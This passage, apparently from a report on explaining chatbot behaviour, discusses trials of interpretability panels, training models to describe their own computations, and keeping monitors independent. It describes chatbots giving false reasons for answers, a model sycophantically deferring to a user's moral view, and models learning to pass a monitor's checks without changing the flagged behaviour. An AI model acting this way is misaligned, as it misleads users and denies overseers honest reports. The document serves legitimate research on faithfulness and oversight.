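None of these options has been tested on conflicts between a chatbot's stated reason and a panel. Orgad and colleagues argue that explanations for users should be judged mainly by whether people make better decisions with them. A trial can test this if the researchers know which account is right in every conversation they show participants.

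Researchers can control which account is right by setting the cause of the chatbot's answer themselves. In half of the conflicts, they secretly instruct the chatbot to leave out direct flights for users who seem poor, so the panel's account is right. In the other half, they give it a timetable without direct flights, so the chatbot's stated reason is right. In both, the traveller mentions the warehouse, the panel shows "lower, 82%", and the chatbot says it based its answer on the available routes. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers confirm each cause with prompt edits and steering. They also include conversations without a conflict so that participants don't learn to expect one.

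Each participant sees one conversation with one randomly chosen type of display. One group gets the plain panel, and the others get labels, a notice or a test result. Participants can do what real users could, such as ask a follow-up question or open a mock airline website. They then predict whether the chatbot would list direct flights for a traveller who made the same request without mentioning the warehouse. The two accounts imply different predictions, so a participant's prediction shows which account they relied on. A small payment for a correct prediction gives participants a reason to take care.

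Participants also rate their trust in the chatbot and in the panel, and say how comfortable they felt with the reading. These invented results show why trust alone would not be enough:

| Display | Correct when the panel is right | Correct when the stated reason is right | Average | Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain panel | 85% | 35% | 60% | 4.8 |
| Test result | 75% | 65% | 70% | 4.8 |

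Trust is the same in both groups. With the plain panel, most people believe the reading whether or not it is right. Seeing the test result makes people slightly worse at recognising when the panel is right but much better at recognising when the chatbot is right. A display that persuaded everyone to believe the panel would average 50% accuracy across the two kinds of case, however much people liked it.

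The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups with one judgement per person, the approximate number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct judgements. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise from 60% to 70%,

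n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 353

or about 350 people per group. With 30 people per group, roughly the size of the PatchLens study, the trial could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 90%.

Comparing three new displays with the plain panel would require four groups of 350, or 1,400 people. The researchers should also use a stricter significance threshold, because each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by three raises the requirement to about 470 people per group. If the researchers also want to detect a rise from 60% to 70% separately for conflicts where the panel is right and conflicts where the chatbot is right, they would need about 350 people for each kind of conflict, or 700 per group, even at the 5% threshold.

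Asking each person for several judgements reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. If *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the total number of judgements has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight judgements each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so the trial would need about 850 judgements from about 106 people in each group. But people who see several conflicts in a row may start looking for them, which ordinary users would not do.

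The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success. A reasonable standard would be that correct predictions rise by at least 10 percentage points, with no meaningful fall for either kind of conflict. By that standard, the test result in the table would need a closer look, because correct predictions fell from 85% to 75% when the panel was right. Lower trust in the chatbot would count against a display only if participants also began to reject complete flight lists.

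## Changing the chatbot so that its account is more accurate

A better display can warn the Hawaii traveller about the explanation "I went by the available routes", but the chatbot will still give it. Builders can also try to improve the explanation itself by giving the chatbot the panel's readings, training it to describe its own computations, or training it to say when it can't tell what influenced an answer.

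### Giving the chatbot the panel's readings

Supplying the readings requires no training. When the traveller asks why the list had no direct flights, the software looks up the readings from the turn in which the chatbot wrote the list and adds a note to the prompt: "While you wrote the list, a probe read your representation of the user's socioeconomic status as 'lower', with a score of 82%. Nobody has tested whether this affected the list. Take it into account in your explanation."

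A good reply would be: "I listed routes I knew of, but I may also have assumed you wanted a cheap flight. I can't tell whether that affected the list. Would you like me to include direct flights?" This is more useful than the original explanation, and the traveller doesn't have to interpret a percentage.

The note should go into a separate copy of the conversation, which the software discards after the chatbot gives its explanation. If the note stayed in the chat, the chatbot would process the words "socioeconomic status: lower" before recommending hotels, and the note could cause the influence it was supposed to reveal.

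The chatbot still has to work out whether the reading mattered. In *Would this change your answer?*, interpretability tools did not help outside models with such questions, and a chatbot might do no better with readings of its own activations. If the builder has already run a counterfactual test on similar questions, the test result would be more useful in the note than the 82%.

### Training the chatbot to describe its own computations

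Training can teach a model things about itself that ordinary training does not reward. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, Belinda Li and colleagues at Transluce and MIT used interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. They trained models to answer three types of question:

- What does this feature represent? The model receives a direction from the activations in place of a word, and describes the kind of text that activates it, such as "city names". The correct answers were Neuronpedia's labels for sparse autoencoder features.
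- What would happen if these activations changed? The researchers swapped activations between sentences, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome. The correct answer recorded whether the model's output changed, and to what.
- What would happen without this part of the prompt? The correct answers came from a cue experiment, with a line such as "Hint: A" added to multiple-choice questions.

Training minimised

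loss = −average of log p(e | q)

where *q* is the question, *e* is the correct explanation, and p(e | q) is the probability the model gives to that explanation. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct explanations.

The table compares models that explained themselves with others that had the same training. For the second and third tasks, a prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what it would become.

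| Task | Model trained to explain itself | Different model trained to explain it | Model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (score out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Predict the effect of changed activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The model to be explained was Llama-3.1-8B in the first row and Qwen3-8B in the other two. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half the cases.

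The models explained themselves better than a different model could, which suggests privileged access. For features, however, the advantage may come from using similar activations. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features just as well as it did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but it scored 74 after the researchers fitted a translation between the two models' activations.

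Similar activations are a less obvious explanation for Qwen's 25-point lead on the hint task, because both models saw only text. But the CHIVE researchers found no such advantage when they trained models on a wider range of behaviour. Builders therefore shouldn't assume that the chatbot has to explain itself. A separate model trained on the same test results might do as well, without changing the chatbot.

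Li and colleagues see such explanations as an alternative to special interfaces like TalkTuner, because users could get them in the chat itself. They say future models could learn to describe the traits they infer about users, which is what the Hawaii traveller needs. They also warn that people may rely too heavily on self-descriptions, and say that in high-stakes uses these must always be checked with more rigorous methods.

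### Explaining the model that users actually talk to

In that study, the researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which stayed fixed. If a company released the copy as its chatbot, the training might also have changed how the copy answers questions. Its explanations could then be accurate about the original but wrong about the copy itself.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a particular cue, and took the correct explanations from its behaviour before training. They minimised

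loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

The second term penalises the model for answering differently from the original, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The model's answers still changed somewhat, so some of the training explanations no longer fitted its behaviour.

When the model's current behaviour differed from its old behaviour, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements about posts on Reddit, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. With it, the explanations changed with the behaviour even though the training answers stayed the same, which Guo and colleagues call "introspective coupling".

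They also looked for a link inside the model by copying activations from one prompt to another, one layer and token position at a time, and measuring the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation had come to depend on much of the same computation as the answer.

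The training explanations did not need to be perfect. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues regenerated them throughout training and made a fixed share of them wrong. The coupling appeared when at least 70% matched the model's current behaviour, but not at 60%. It also persisted when all the training explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples, though the accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Agreement is probably not the only condition for the coupling, given some evidence from experiments with training speed.

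Coupling could help companies that regularly update their chatbots. In another experiment, the model learned new answers to nonsense questions without seeing explanations for them. For 90.5% of these questions, it then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. Its explanations also continued to match its behavior when it trained on warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic. However, each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot trained on hints could explain the influence of a user's apparent income.

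### How far the training carries over

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared planted cues with more general questions. They trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, rather than a later explanation. A second model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer a changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator can predict the answer, and training favours the rewritten version.

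For cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", the changed question leaves the cue out. The researchers measured success with

G-mean = √( recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) )

Recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects from the reasoning. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an influence in which the simulator detects one. A model that always cited the cue as an influence would have perfect recall but a G-mean of zero.

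Training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting for better explanations was much less effective than training. Of several prompts for Qwen3-235B, including one that described the test, the best scored 25 points below the trained version of the model.

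In one example, a user asked whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was unacceptable, but then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and gave the same answer as before. The method rewards models for disclosing an influence, whether or not that influence is good. A Hawaii chatbot trained this way might admit that it relied on the traveller's apparent income and still leave out the direct flights.

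For the general questions, another model wrote variations, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy on these rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and found that training in one did not carry over to the other.

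The method did carry over to cues that were new to the model and favoured an answer, but it hardly worked for cues against one, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This could matter for the Hawaii flights, because the suspected influence works against an option.

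Other results are more encouraging but also limited. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for disclosing factors that affected their decisions. The models' scores on a faithfulness measure rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks left out of training. The CHIVE researchers achieved broader transfer by training on tests of many behaviours, which suggests that varied training data matters.

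Builders should also measure the accuracy of a chatbot's explanations separately from its performance. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions during training and then appeared suddenly. A model that has learned its task may therefore still be unable to explain how it does it.

For the Hawaii chatbot, a builder could write many pairs of travel questions, with and without a remark that hints at the user's income. The builder would sample answers to both versions, then train the chatbot to predict whether removing the remark would change its recommendations. The builder should keep some types of remark out of training and use them to test whether the chatbot has learned more than a list of suspicious phrases.

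### Training the chatbot to say when it can't tell

A chatbot that cannot explain an answer reliably could say so. A disclaimer on every explanation would be easy to add but of little use, because it would not help the traveller tell good explanations from bad ones. A disclaimer can also be false, as when LLaMa2Chat said that it could not make assumptions about a user's gender.

Measured test results make selective training possible. The builder asks whether a remark affected the answer and lets the chatbot reply "yes", "no" or "I can't tell". A correct "yes" or "no" earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and "I can't tell" earns nothing. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

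p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p > c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the chatbot does best by answering only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A higher penalty makes it more cautious, which would suit medical advice better than restaurant suggestions.

The method works only if the chatbot can tell easy cases from hard ones. If it were right 60% of the time on every type of question, it would learn to say "I can't tell" to everything. Builders should therefore report both how often it gives an explanation and how often those explanations are right.

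Withholding some explanations should make the rest more accurate only if the chatbot has learned which ones are likely to be wrong. Suppose that 60 of its 100 explanations are correct. If it withheld 40 at random, about 36 of the remaining 60 would be correct, or 60%. If only 12 of the 40 it withheld were correct, 48 of the remaining 60 would be correct, or 80%.

Such training could support rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to reduce the impact of an assistant's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. A chatbot that says "I can't tell" and suggests checking an airline's website would do both.

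OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec and found overall rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures combine many kinds of rules, so they don't measure how often the models describe their own reasoning accurately.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude may keep its reasons for declining a task to itself, but must be open that it isn't helping. Claude must also not deceive users in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to, and it should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. Inventing a misleading reason, rather than withholding the real one, would break these rules.

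However, a rule against deception is not enough to correct the explanation about flights, because a chatbot without information about what caused its list may give a false reason with no intention to mislead. It needs either that information or training to recognize when the information is missing.

### Why copied agreement is not evidence

The main objection to using the panel to improve the chatbot is that their accounts may no longer be independent. A chatbot that copies the panel will agree with it even when the panel is wrong.

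The earlier invented example shows the effect on the probabilities. After the panel flagged the traveller's status, the probability of a real influence was 53%. Now suppose that a chatbot trained on test results confirms 60% of the flags that are right and 10% of those that are wrong. If it confirms this one, the probability becomes

(0.53 × 0.60) / (0.53 × 0.60 + 0.47 × 0.10) = 87%

A chatbot that always repeats the panel confirms every flag, right or wrong:

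(0.53 × 1) / (0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 1) = 53%

The second chatbot's confirmation adds nothing. A chatbot that copied half the time and otherwise judged like the first one would fall in between:

| Chatbot | Confirms a correct flag | Confirms a false flag | Chance of influence after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| Copies half the time | 80% | 55% | 62% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 53% |

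Copying also removes a useful warning, because the copying chatbot never disputes a flag. The chatbot that judges separately disputes nine out of ten false flags, and when it disputes a flag, the probability of an influence falls from 53% to 33%. A builder who counted conflicts would see them disappear and might think the explanations had become more accurate. Travellers would see the two accounts agree and would probably trust both more, even though they had no better reason to.

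The same problem can arise through training. In the first of Li and colleagues' tasks, a model that repeats a wrong Neuronpedia label gets full marks. More generally, training a model to pass a monitor's checks can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to produce output that passes without changing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

Builders can test whether the chatbot is copying the note it was given by changing "lower" to "upper" in the note and leaving the earlier conversation and its activations unchanged. If the chatbot then says it took the traveller for a wealthy person, it is repeating the note.

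They can also do the reverse, steering the represented status while keeping the visible text and the note the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to be "grounded", meaning that changing the internal property would change the report. Its experiments tested this by altering the activations while keeping the text fixed.

A model can fail such a test even if it has never seen a panel. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning for introspection leads to "causal bypass", which seems to mean that the model's report no longer depends on the state it describes. Intervening during training fixed the problem, according to the study, so builders may need to alter activations during training as well as in the final test.

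### Keeping the check independent

One reply to the objection is to train the chatbot on measured counterfactual results instead of the panel's readings. If the panel flags status but removing the warehouse remark leaves the list unchanged, the chatbot learns to say that the remark made no difference. Because it can then disagree with the panel when the panel is wrong, its agreement is again evidence that the panel is right.

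If the builder trains the chatbot only on conversations that the panel flagged, the chatbot will learn nothing about influences that the panel misses. A random sample avoids this problem, but it requires more tests to find the same number of real influences. If the chatbot is supposed to report on the represented status and not only on the remark, the builder should also use steering in addition to prompt edits.

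Another reply is to keep one tool out of training. The builder could, for instance, train the chatbot with test results and the output of an activation oracle, and save a probe for checking. The builder must also not use the probe to choose which version of the chatbot to release. If the builder trained ten versions and released the one that agreed with the probe most often, that agreement would be weaker evidence because the probe had influenced the choice.

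Training may change the activations, so the builder has to check that the probe still works on the new version. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) found that training models to answer questions about their internal states did not harm what probes could read, though it might change the models' behaviour. The builder therefore also has to repeat the behavioural tests.

A separate tool is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two probes trained on the same generated conversations could learn the same stereotypes about how poorer people write, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. A reserved set of counterfactual tests is a better check because it measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than interpreting its activations again.

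Developers can still give the chatbot the panel's readings. Many travellers would understand a sentence in the chat better than a dial beside it. But the chatbot should attribute the readings to the panel, for example by saying "The panel estimates that I assumed a low income", so that the traveller doesn't count the chat and the panel as separate sources.
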